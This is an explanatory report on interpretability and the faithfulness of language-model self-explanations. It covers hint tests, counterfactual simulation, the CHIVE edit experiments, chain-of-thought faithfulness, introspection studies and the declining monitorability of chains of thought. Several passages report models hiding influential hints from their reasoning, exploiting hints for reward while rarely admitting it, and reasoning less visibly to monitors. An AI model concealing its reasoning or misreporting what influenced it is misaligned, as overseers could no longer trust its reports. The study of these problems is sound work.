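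Lindsey also says the work had become more urgent, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less from what it writes. Anthropic also needs to investigate why its models have misbehaved, including by attacking real computer systems. For this, a tool that gives a good lead today may be more useful than a complete theory in ten years. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and co-authors, describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

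Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is more optimistic about understanding networks directly. Cammarata, who helped find some of the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread it. He now thinks most apparent mixtures arise because a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things too. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

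Cammarata's preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations separately. He estimates that about 90 per cent of these sets of activations had one main job and about 7 per cent had two related jobs, while he did not yet understand the other 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons in an older model interpretable. He warns that the new figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one tries to explain.

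In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Turning off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations they studied increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Software agents also wrote a description of each neuron, which another model used to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. These predictions were right 95 per cent of the time when the comparison passages were random text. When the researchers disabled a neuron and simulated its strong activations from the description, they repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage.

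This is much better evidence than a list of plausible labels, because the descriptions had to predict something and the simulated neurons had to perform some of the real ones' functions. But random text is an easy comparison, since a neuron that fires for Colorado should be quiet in most passages. A small average error could also hide a large effect on a few unusual prompts. In a reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) calls the work well thought through but recalls that the field originally aimed, among other things, to anticipate problems nobody had yet seen. The reply also points out that outsiders can't tell whether Goodfire's techniques would work on companies' private models.

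Anthropic can be right to put immediate safety work first even if Goodfire is right that most neurons have an intelligible function. If Goodfire is right, researchers would have names for many of the variables in a network's causal model, which they have mostly lacked. They would still have to work out which of those variables caused a particular output. And 7.8 per cent of a large model's neurons is far too many to list for a loan applicant, so someone would have to choose the few relevant to her question.

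## Testing whether an explanation matches the system's behaviour

Suppose the lender replaces its program with a language model, which refuses an applicant and writes that her employment history is too short. Testing this explanation requires finding out independently what affected the decision and comparing that with what the model wrote. Researchers have several tests for this, and an unfaithful explanation can pass some much more easily than others.

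### Editing the explanation

One of the weakest tests changes only the explanation. In the version used by *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), the model first answers a question given its own explanation. It then rewrites the explanation to support a different answer, changing as little as possible. In a new session, the model gets the same question with the rewritten explanation. If it switches to the new answer, the original explanation counts as faithful.

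However, the model may just be following the text it has been given. If "her employment history is too short" becomes "her employment history is long enough", the model may well approve the loan, even if it originally refused because of her debts. So the test shows that an explanation can influence an answer, but not that it describes what produced the original answer.

### The hint test

In a hint test, researchers plant a possible cause themselves, so they know what to look for in the explanation. Miles Turpin and colleagues made the method well known in 2023. It works as follows:

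1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. If the model gives B with the hint but not without it, conclude that the hint influenced the answer.
4. Check whether the explanation mentions the hint. If it gives only other reasons, it is unfaithful.

Each version needs several runs because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Herrewijnen and colleagues criticise faithfulness tests for overlooking this variation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, ask each question ten times with the hint and ten times without. They count the hint as influential if it raises the share of matching answers by at least 50 percentage points, and as not influential if it changes that share by at most 15.

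A hint test can prove that an explanation left out a cause, but passing it proves little, because a model might mention the hint and still leave out everything else that affected its answer. The test also stops working when models ignore the hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues) calls this the vanishing signal problem. It reports that Claude Opus 4 began to ignore such hints reliably and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Resisting hints is an improvement, but the model's explanations of other decisions may be no more faithful than before.

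### Comparing influence with mention

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) introduced a similar test that inserts ordinary words instead of hints. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, give an example in which the model Qwen2.5-72B was given a text about an older man sweeping the ground and another person entering a building. It had to judge whether the text implied that the man was outdoors, and was almost certain that the text left this open. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", the model became 94 per cent confident that he was outdoors. Its explanation cited the sweeping but not the word "greyish".

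*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out a loophole in the insertion test. A model that repeats the whole question as its explanation always mentions every influential word, so it gets a perfect score without identifying which words mattered. The paper found a milder version of this on one set of common-sense questions, where models seemed unusually faithful because their long explanations repeated much of the question, including words that had made no difference.

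Their solution was to check whether explanations mention influential words more often than other words. Suppose researchers insert 100 words, one at a time, and sort the results:

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| The word changed the answer | 30 | 20 |
| The word did not change the answer | 10 | 40 |

The correlation between influence and mention is the product of the two counts where they agree, minus the product of the two where they disagree, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

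(30 × 40 − 20 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 40 × 60) = 1,000 / 2,449 ≈ 0.41

A score of 1 would mean that the explanations mentioned exactly the words that mattered, and 0 would mean that mentioning a word gave no information about its influence. The next table compares this model with three others whose explanations do not depend on influence.

| Model | Influential words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Score on the insertion test | Correlation |
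|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Mentions every word | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 100% | 0 |
| Mentions nine words in ten at random | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 90% | 0 |
| Mentions no words | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0% | 0 |

Mentioning everything gains nothing because every extra mention of an influential word comes with an extra mention of one that didn't matter. (Strictly, the formula gives 0 divided by 0 for a model that mentions every word or none. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, treat both as 0.)

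The 2024 version measured how much a word shifted the model's probabilities, which companies do not always disclose. The simpler version above needs only the model's answers, and Siegel and colleagues found that it gave similar results across a wide range of models.

The correlation also depends on the share of inserted words that are influential. If the model above still mentioned 60 per cent of influential words and 20 per cent of others, but only one word in a hundred was influential, its score would fall from 0.41 to about 0.10. Influential words can be about this rare in practice. On one task, only 1.4 per cent of insertions changed Qwen's answer. When influential words are rare, short explanations tend to score higher. To correct for this, Siegel and colleagues ask each model for explanations of different lengths and calculate an AUROC for how well its mentions separate influential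 words from the rest.

Both scores depend on whether an explanation mentions a word, but not on how it uses the word. A model could write "She is a careful applicant, so I refused the loan" and get credit for mentioning "careful", even though the explanation makes little sense. It could also lose credit for using a synonym. The test inserts only single adjectives and adverbs, so it can miss other parts of the question that affected the answer.

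### Predicting what the model will do next

A more demanding test is whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers. Researchers had already asked people to infer a model's answer from the explanation that came with it, but the explanation often revealed the answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues addressed this problem in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) instead tested explanations that models write in their own words by measuring counterfactual simulatability, the degree to which an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on altered inputs.

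If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model. GPT-4 did something similar when asked whether it was hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It said yes, because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. But it also said pork belly was not hard to find in Casablanca.

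Chen and colleagues scored explanations on precision, the share of readers' predictions that matched the model's answers, and on generality, the variety of questions whose answers an explanation let readers predict. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81 to 84 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Precision was almost uncorrelated (about 0.02) with how plausible people found the explanations, so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make the explanations more accurate.

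High precision can be misleading, because a reader who knows the first answer may predict the second without any explanation. Later studies therefore have observers predict twice, first without the explanation and then with it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports the improvement as a share of the largest one possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

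If observers are right 80 per cent of the time without an explanation and 85 per cent with one, the gain is the 0.05 improvement divided by the original error rate of 0.20, or 0.25. The study used real records, such as those of heart patients, and paired each with another that differed in at most two details. Five AI models made the predictions. Explanations from all 18 models tested improved the predictions, with gains of 0.11 to 0.37. But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

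### Do self-explanations help people predict?

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 volunteers read a question and GPT-4's answer, then predict GPT-4's answer to a related question, with and without its explanation.

Explanations raised participants' accuracy in predicting the model only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but the gain is so small that it might come from looking at the question a second time. The rise in confidence is more worrying because the predictions were hardly more accurate.

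The volunteers' notes show that explanations helped most when they stated a rule that applied to the new question. But volunteers could go wrong by relying on a convincing detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

The choice of new questions also affected accuracy, which rose by 6 points when Hong and Roth added background facts to the original question but fell by 2 when GPT-3.5 wrote the new question. AI judges improved far more than people did, by about 15 points for a stronger judge and 31 for a weaker one. On the questions that people also answered, the AI judge made the same prediction as they did only about 60 per cent of the time. These results suggest that people may not improve when an AI judge does, although Chen and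 colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

Even with a clear gain, the explanation may name something that only accompanies the real cause, so researchers also need experiments that change one without the other.

### The CHIVE study

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues published a way to run such experiments on thousands of behaviours that nobody had planted. They call it CHIVE, for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It has four steps:

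1. **Sample.** Run the model under study 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Have another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, look for surprising behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of the responses. It writes a yes-or-no question for detecting that behaviour, which stays the same from then on.
3. **Investigate.** Have an AI agent guess at causes and test them. Each experiment edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. An investigation typically includes 10 to 15 experiments.
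4. **Verify.** Have a judge model score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and keep only investigations with high scores.

In one case, a user asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to one less than its first input, then adds its second input. So randomNum(10, 2) gives a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. Other edits narrowed down the cause:

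| Edit to the prompt | Answers with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename both inputs "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename only "max" | 17% |
| Rename only "min" | 7% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Keep the names but remove the rest of the script | 93% |
| Keep the names but add a comment saying what each input does | 73% |

Gemma seems to have relied on the usual meanings of "max" and "min" instead of following the arithmetic. Changing either name prevented most of the mistakes, so each name passes the but-for test.

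Karvonen and colleagues use the experiments, rather than the agent's explanations, to decide what is true, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They turn the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more, label it false if the edit changed the rate by 15 or less, and drop anything in between. The claim about "a" and "b" is therefore true, and one about removing the rest of the script would be false. The edit to "upper" and "lower" changed the rate by 30 points, so it would produce no claim.

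The false claims are hard to dismiss because each began as a guess that the agent judged worth testing. The researchers also removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, or results they could not reproduce, which left 1,294 of Gemma's 4,433 claims.

### Three tools that gave no help

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders, which are tools for reading a model's activations. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, saw the conversation transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It did this once with the transcript alone and once with each tool, which it could use up to five times per claim. The researchers repeated the test with two other predictors. The table gives the AUROC scores for claims about Gemma.

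| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools also didn't help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, or on the unfiltered claims. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings, without success. The result is more convincing because several of the researchers had helped develop activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, and so had little reason to want the tools to fail.

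The autoencoder's text usually mentioned both the behaviour and the thing an edit would change, but the researchers found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 (0.6 per cent) of the 479 claims whose edit changed the behaviour. When they read the text for every token, not just those the predictor had chosen, the figure rose to only 1.2 per cent. Vaguer clues were common but added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the transcript.

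Without a stated link, the predictor had to guess, and the text could mislead it. In one conversation, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from an unrelated tool's default setting. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's text mentioned famous streamers. Given that text, the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference, although it had predicted correctly from the transcript alone.

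### Why the tools could find planted behaviours

The same kinds of tools have clearly helped in auditing games, where researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and an investigator tries to find it. In one game, the model had learned to keep a word secret. Investigators could find the word by looking for concepts that were active just before the model replied but appeared nowhere in the conversation.

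This doesn't work for randomNum, because the names "max" and "min" are already in the prompt. An investigator needs to know whether they caused the mistake, and finding them in the activations doesn't show that. A tool that does well in auditing games may therefore be good at spotting something out of place but poor at explaining ordinary behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that these tools offer much advantage in suggesting explanations. Defenders often say the tools are meant for this, not for choosing between explanations. Karvonen and colleagues took four causes that researchers had found with the natural language autoencoder, including the faulty training data behind Claude's replies in Russian, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour in each case. In at least 6 of 10 attempts for each case, the models named the right cause among their first three guesses.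 Four cases are too few to settle the matter, and people who already knew the answers wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier.

### What the CHIVE result leaves open

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their test is a stand-in for the problems they care about. Anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see what happens. Tools for reading activations matter most when no clean edit exists, for instance when a model may have behaved well because it suspected a test but never said so. If a tool fails on the easier cases, that suggests it may fail on these harder ones too, but the two kinds of case may differ in ways that matter.

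The study also limited the predictor to reading. It excluded activation patching because changing the activations comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to predict. The results therefore aren't evidence against patching, and they don't show why the three tools failed. The tools may have missed a causal link that is present in the activations, or the link may be visible only in the weights or in the connections between parts of the network. Some of the edits may also be impossible to predict without running them, so nobody knows how well a perfect tool would do.

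The experiments can also miss causes, because the filters favour edits that change one thing. Like the but-for test, such an edit may show no effect when another cause would have been enough on its own, so an investigator who suspects two such causes should remove both together. A full investigation costs about two dollars, so running the experiment is often cheaper than debating the explanation.

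## Asking a language model to explain itself

Asking the model is easier than running experiments on it, and most users have no other option. If the lender's language model refuses an applicant, she can type "Why?" and get a fluent answer in seconds. The answer's value as an explanation depends partly on whether the model wrote its reasons before or after the decision.

### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

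A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on what came before it. If the lender's model writes "Her debt is 20,000, which is over the limit" and then "Refuse", the sentence about debt is part of the input that produces the decision. If it instead writes "Refuse" first and adds the sentence when the applicant asks, the sentence cannot have affected the decision. Researchers call reasoning written before the answer a chain of thought, while reasons given afterwards are only a rationale.

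A rationale can still be accurate, because the model can draw on activations it computed while deciding, but nothing guarantees that it is. A chain of thought can affect the answer, but it may not, since the model still has the question and might answer directly from it.

In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) altered one of a model's written steps to test whether the model used it. The models had to track the letters A to D in four boxes through a series of swaps, writing out the contents after each swap. Suppose the boxes hold A, B, C, D, and after swapping the first two the model writes B, A, C, D. Xin would change that line to a wrong one, such as C, A, B, D, and let the model continue. If the next instruction is to swap the last two boxes, a model that relies on the written line will reach C, A, D, B, while one that has kept track internally will reach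 B, A, D, C.

The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion weights, gave the answer that followed from the altered line only 16 to 18 per cent of the time, partly because they were bad at tracking swaps in general. The largest, with 14 billion, did so 97 to 100 per cent of the time. The models needed the chain of thought to do the task, since without it even the best did no better than chance (one in 24) on problems with four or more swaps.

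Many tasks don't need a chain of thought. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" reasoning, where a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. Xin cites a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues in which larger models often depended less on their chains of thought. Xin's own results on the easiest problems, which had only two swaps, hint at the same effect of size. The smallest Qwen3 assistant model solved 9 per cent of them without writing steps, and the largest solved 58 per cent. A bigger model may therefore not need to write out its working on a task where a smaller one does.

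### What chains of thought leave out

Even when a model uses its chain of thought, the text can omit something that influenced the model's answer. Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by planting hints in questions. Some were suggestions from a supposed expert, and others were patterns in the positions of the correct answers to example questions. The hints swayed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

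Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of these models with six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that in these tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so the length of an explanation is not evidence that it is complete. When further training led a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

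Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with the same six kinds of hint. The share of influential hints that the models acknowledged ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Small differences between models probably mean little, because three ways of scoring the same 10,276 answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

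Another of Young's results matters more for ordinary users. A keyword search found signs that the model had acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. Young suspects that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A keyword search may not support that conclusion, because it can't easily distinguish admitting the use of a hint from mentioning it in order to reject it. Still, someone who reads only the final answer will miss much of what the model wrote about the hint.

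A hint can also shape the reasoning itself. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had got the answer 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but an attribution graph indicated that it had worked backwards to this figure by dividing the suggested answer by 5. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the chain of thought ended at that one instead. The figure of 0.8 probably helped to produce the final answer, so this chain might well pass a test like Xin's, even though it was unfaithful about where the 0.8 came from.

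Karvonen and colleagues also ran their automated investigations on reasoning models and found unfaithful chains of thought on prompts without planted hints. They found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even for a reader who could see the whole chain.

### Is written reasoning becoming less informative?

In September 2026, safety researchers said that OpenAI's model Astra was doing less of its reasoning in visible text, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026). Two months later, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a study of why this might happen more generally.

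Pachocki and co-authors measured how much models can do without writing reasoning, and how far models can control what they write in a chain of thought. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could do more without written reasoning, and some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. A model with more control could, in principle, keep something out of its chain of thought. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but they expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

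The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, has come to a similar view. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

This is compatible with Xin's results. A model has to write out its steps only when it can't solve a problem without them, and newer models can solve more problems without writing. Xin's largest model was also small by 2026 standards. A chain of thought for a long calculation may stay informative for some time. But a strong model could probably make a loan decision based on three facts without writing anything, so its chain of thought for that decision deserves less trust.

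### How Claude added 36 and 59

A rationale can be wrong even about simple arithmetic. The Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to give the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it correctly answered "95". The attribution graph showed two paths working in parallel. One added a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave a total near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, and determined that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

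The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method children learn at school, but the graph showed a different one.

The researchers tested the last-digit path by intervening on it. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active when the model read a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model apparently got the year of publication, 1995, by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which shows that the last-digit path affects the model's answers.

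The researchers think the rationale was wrong because the model learned to explain addition differently from how it learned to add. Training adjusted its weights until its predictions were right, which produced the two paths it uses to add. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, which describe carrying the 1. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers similarly gave commonly accepted reasons for their choices.

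In Miller's terms, the school method justifies the answer 95 but does not explain why the model wrote it. That justification is enough for someone who only wants to check the sum, but it could lead an engineer investigating wrong sums to look for a carrying error when the model doesn't carry.

### Asking for an edit that changes the answer

It is better to ask for an explanation that the user can check, such as a counterfactual self-explanation. The user asks the model to change an input just enough to reverse its answer, then gives it the changed input to see whether the answer reverses.

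Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models with between 1 and 72 billion weights. One task was to label film reviews as positive or negative, and the other was to judge whether one sentence followed from another. The test had three stages:

1. The model labels a review, such as "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience", which it calls negative.
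2. The researchers ask for a minimal edit that would make the label positive. In their example, the model writes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising".
3. The model labels the edited review without seeing the earlier stages. If it answers "positive", the edit has succeeded.

In 2025, Harry Mayne and colleagues concluded that language models don't know their own decision boundaries and that such explanations are unreliable. In the newer study, success depended heavily on model size. The table gives the share of edits that flipped the model's answer, averaged over three prompting methods.

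| Task and model family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LLaMA-3 | 4% | 89% |
| Film reviews, Qwen-2.5 | 12% | 87% |
| Sentence pairs, LLaMA-3 | 20% | 88% |
| Sentence pairs, Qwen-2.5 | 51% | 94% |

On average, the share of successful flips rose by 11.9 percentage points with each doubling in model size, but the improvement does not continue at that rate. With the simplest prompt, LLaMA-3's success on film reviews rose only from 80 to 82 per cent between the versions with 8 and 70 billion weights, about three doublings.

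The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Anyone who reads English could turn that review into a positive one without knowing anything about the model, and larger models are better at processing English. A successful flip is therefore weak evidence that a model can locate its own decision boundary. The edit in the example also replaces nearly every descriptive word, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. Changing "dull" alone might have been enough. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text each edit preserved but do not claim the edits were the smallest possible.

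They also tried first asking the model for a rationale, a list of the words that had caused its label, such as "dull" and "predictable". The model could then change only those words. With the rationale, an average of 46 per cent of the model's changes fell on text that human annotators had marked as evidence for the label, up from 40 per cent without it.

Kalyvas and colleagues say that asking for a rationale also made the edits less faithful, but their figures support this only for some models. Averaged over all ten models and both tasks, 62 per cent of edits succeeded with the simplest prompt, 63 per cent with the rationale, and 65 per cent when the first two stages were kept in one conversation. In the three largest Qwen models, however, average success fell from 90 to 84 per cent with the rationale, while the share of their changes that matched the human evidence rose from 46 to 53 per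 cent.

This is probably because a model asked for the important words lists the ones a person would choose, and then can edit only those. If its label depended on something else in the review, changing the listed words won't be enough to flip it. Smaller edits are also less likely to flip a label whichever words they change, which may explain part of the drop. In those three models, the rationale made the explanations more plausible but less useful for predicting what the model would do.

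### Can a model notice a concept inserted into its activations?

A model could pass all these tests by reasoning about the text, without any information about its own internal state. To test for such information, a researcher needs to know what is in the model's activations, for example by inserting something known into them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) describes such experiments on Claude models.

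Lindsey recorded a model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern that represented the word's concept. He told the model that he might insert a "thought" into its activations, added the pattern in some trials, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about. To succeed, the model had to report an insertion before it mentioned the concept. Otherwise, it could have started writing about bread, for example, and inferred from its own words that something was wrong.

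Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. None of the standard Claude models raised a false alarm in 100 trials without an insertion. False alarms were common in some versions trained to avoid refusals, and in models not yet trained to act as assistants. Lindsey also checked whether the inserted patterns simply made a model more likely to say yes, and found that they did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions.

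This is good evidence that models have some usable information about their own workings, which Herrewijnen and colleagues had doubted because of how the models are built. But the 20 per cent figure comes from the most favourable layer and strength. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without an explanation of the experiment, the model seemed to recognise the inserted concept in just 2 of 50 trials.

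The models also added details that they may have invented. Opus 4.1 correctly linked a pattern taken from text in capital letters to shouting, but it also called the pattern "overly intense", which the experiment could not confirm. In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to answer with an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. But if he had also inserted the concept of bread into its activations before that word, the model said it had meant to say the word and made up a reason for having thought of it. Its report depended on its earlier internal state, but its explanation of that state was false.

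Later studies have found the ability in other models, often in a weaker form. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) again reports moderate hit rates and no false alarms across varied prompts, and attributes the ability largely to the later training that turns a model into an assistant. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on large open models. These models could detect that something odd had happened even when they could not reliably identify it, and they made up a concept instead. *Training Introspective Behavior* (Fonseca Rivera, 2025) found that, before any special training, a model with 7 billion weights succeeded in 0.4 per cent of trials and raised false alarms in 6.7 per cent, which would make its reports worthless.

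The wording of the prompt matters too. *Latent Introspection* describes a model that said no concept had been inserted, although its internal activations showed clear signs that it had detected one. These signs faded in the final layers. Giving the model accurate information about how AI introspection works raised its sensitivity from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 per cent. Even then, it identified the concepts only roughly. Its answers conveyed 1.05 bits of information about which of the nine concepts had been inserted, compared with about 3.2 for perfect identification.

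A denial, even from the best of these models, is therefore weak evidence that no concept was inserted. Suppose a researcher inserts a concept in 50 of 100 trials, and the model reports 10 of the insertions with no false alarms. Of the 90 trials in which it reports nothing, 40 contain an insertion. A correct report does not by itself explain the model's answers, because the concept may not have affected any of them.

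### Questions worth asking

The lender's staff will get more from the model if they have it write out its reasoning before it decides, including the applicant's income, her debt and the result of each test. A loan officer can compare those figures with the application and spot a misread debt. An engineer can check whether the model uses what it writes by changing "fail" to "pass" in one step and seeing whether the decision changes accordingly.

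When a model refuses an application, the most useful question to ask it is probably "What is the smallest change to this application that would have made you approve it?" If the model answers that the applicant needs a guarantor, staff can add one and run the application again. If it suggests a guarantor and a higher income, it is worth trying each change separately, because one may be enough.

It also makes sense to ask for several possible causes instead of just one. A language model has a lot of information about what tends to affect decisions, so staff can use its answers as a list of possible causes to test with experiments.

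Questions about how the model carried out a calculation are much less useful, because it may describe the textbook method instead of the one it used. Questions that invite a denial, such as "Did her home town affect your decision?", are also much less useful. Somebody should investigate if the model says yes, but even if it says no, they should change the town on the form and run the application several more times.

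## Training a language model to explain itself

If the lender's model denies that an applicant's home town mattered, but changing the town changes the decision, the staff know what the model should have said. Researchers now collect thousands of such results and train models on them. The method has four steps:

1. Run experiments on the model, for example by removing one fact from each of several thousand applications and recording the new decisions.
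2. Turn each result into a question and an answer, such as "If the applicant had no guarantor, would your decision change?" and "Yes, to a refusal."
3. Train the model to give those answers.
4. Test it on new applications by comparing its answers with the results of new experiments.

Training a model on explanations that people wrote favours plausible text, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned. Here an experiment determines the right answer, even if it seems implausible. But a model could learn to give these answers by noticing patterns in past decisions, without using any information about its own workings.

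### Three things a model can learn to explain

In November 2025, Li and colleagues tried the method with three kinds of question:

- **Features.** What kind of text activates this pattern in your activations? If the pattern is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the answer is "city names". The researchers insert the pattern itself into the question in place of a word.
- **Patching.** If someone patched this activation into your run on "Paris is the capital of", would your next word change, and to what?
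- **Input removal.** If someone removed the line "Hint: A" from this multiple-choice question, would your answer change, and to what?

All three use the same loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = −average of log p(correct explanation | question)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct explanation. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total before averaging, while 0.9 adds only 0.11, so training pushes the model towards correct explanations.

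For features, the correct explanations came from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of labelled features. To score a new description, the researchers had another model use it to predict how active the pattern would be on each word of a text, then calculated the correlation between the predicted and real activity. The table gives these correlations, multiplied by 100, for different models trained to explain Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns cover kinds of pattern that were not in the training data.

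| Explainer | New features | Whole activations | Differences between activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after aligning activations | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without aligning them | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another family | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Copying the label of the most similar known feature | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

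Llama-3.1-8B did better than Qwen and, on most measures, better than a version of Llama about nine times its size. With 0.8 per cent of the training data, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71 per cent of its final score on new features, as rated by another model, while Qwen reached 35 per cent of its own lower final score.

However, the predecessor did about as well as the model itself. The large Llama did much better with a layer trained to translate the small model's activations into the large model's format. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from a similar internal format, which closely related models share.

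On the patching questions, each model also explained itself better than the other model explained it. When the questions were about Qwen3-8B, Qwen got both parts of the answer right 64 per cent of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 54 per cent of the time. When they were about Llama, Llama scored 49 per cent and Qwen 42 per cent. Untrained models scored 5 per cent or less.

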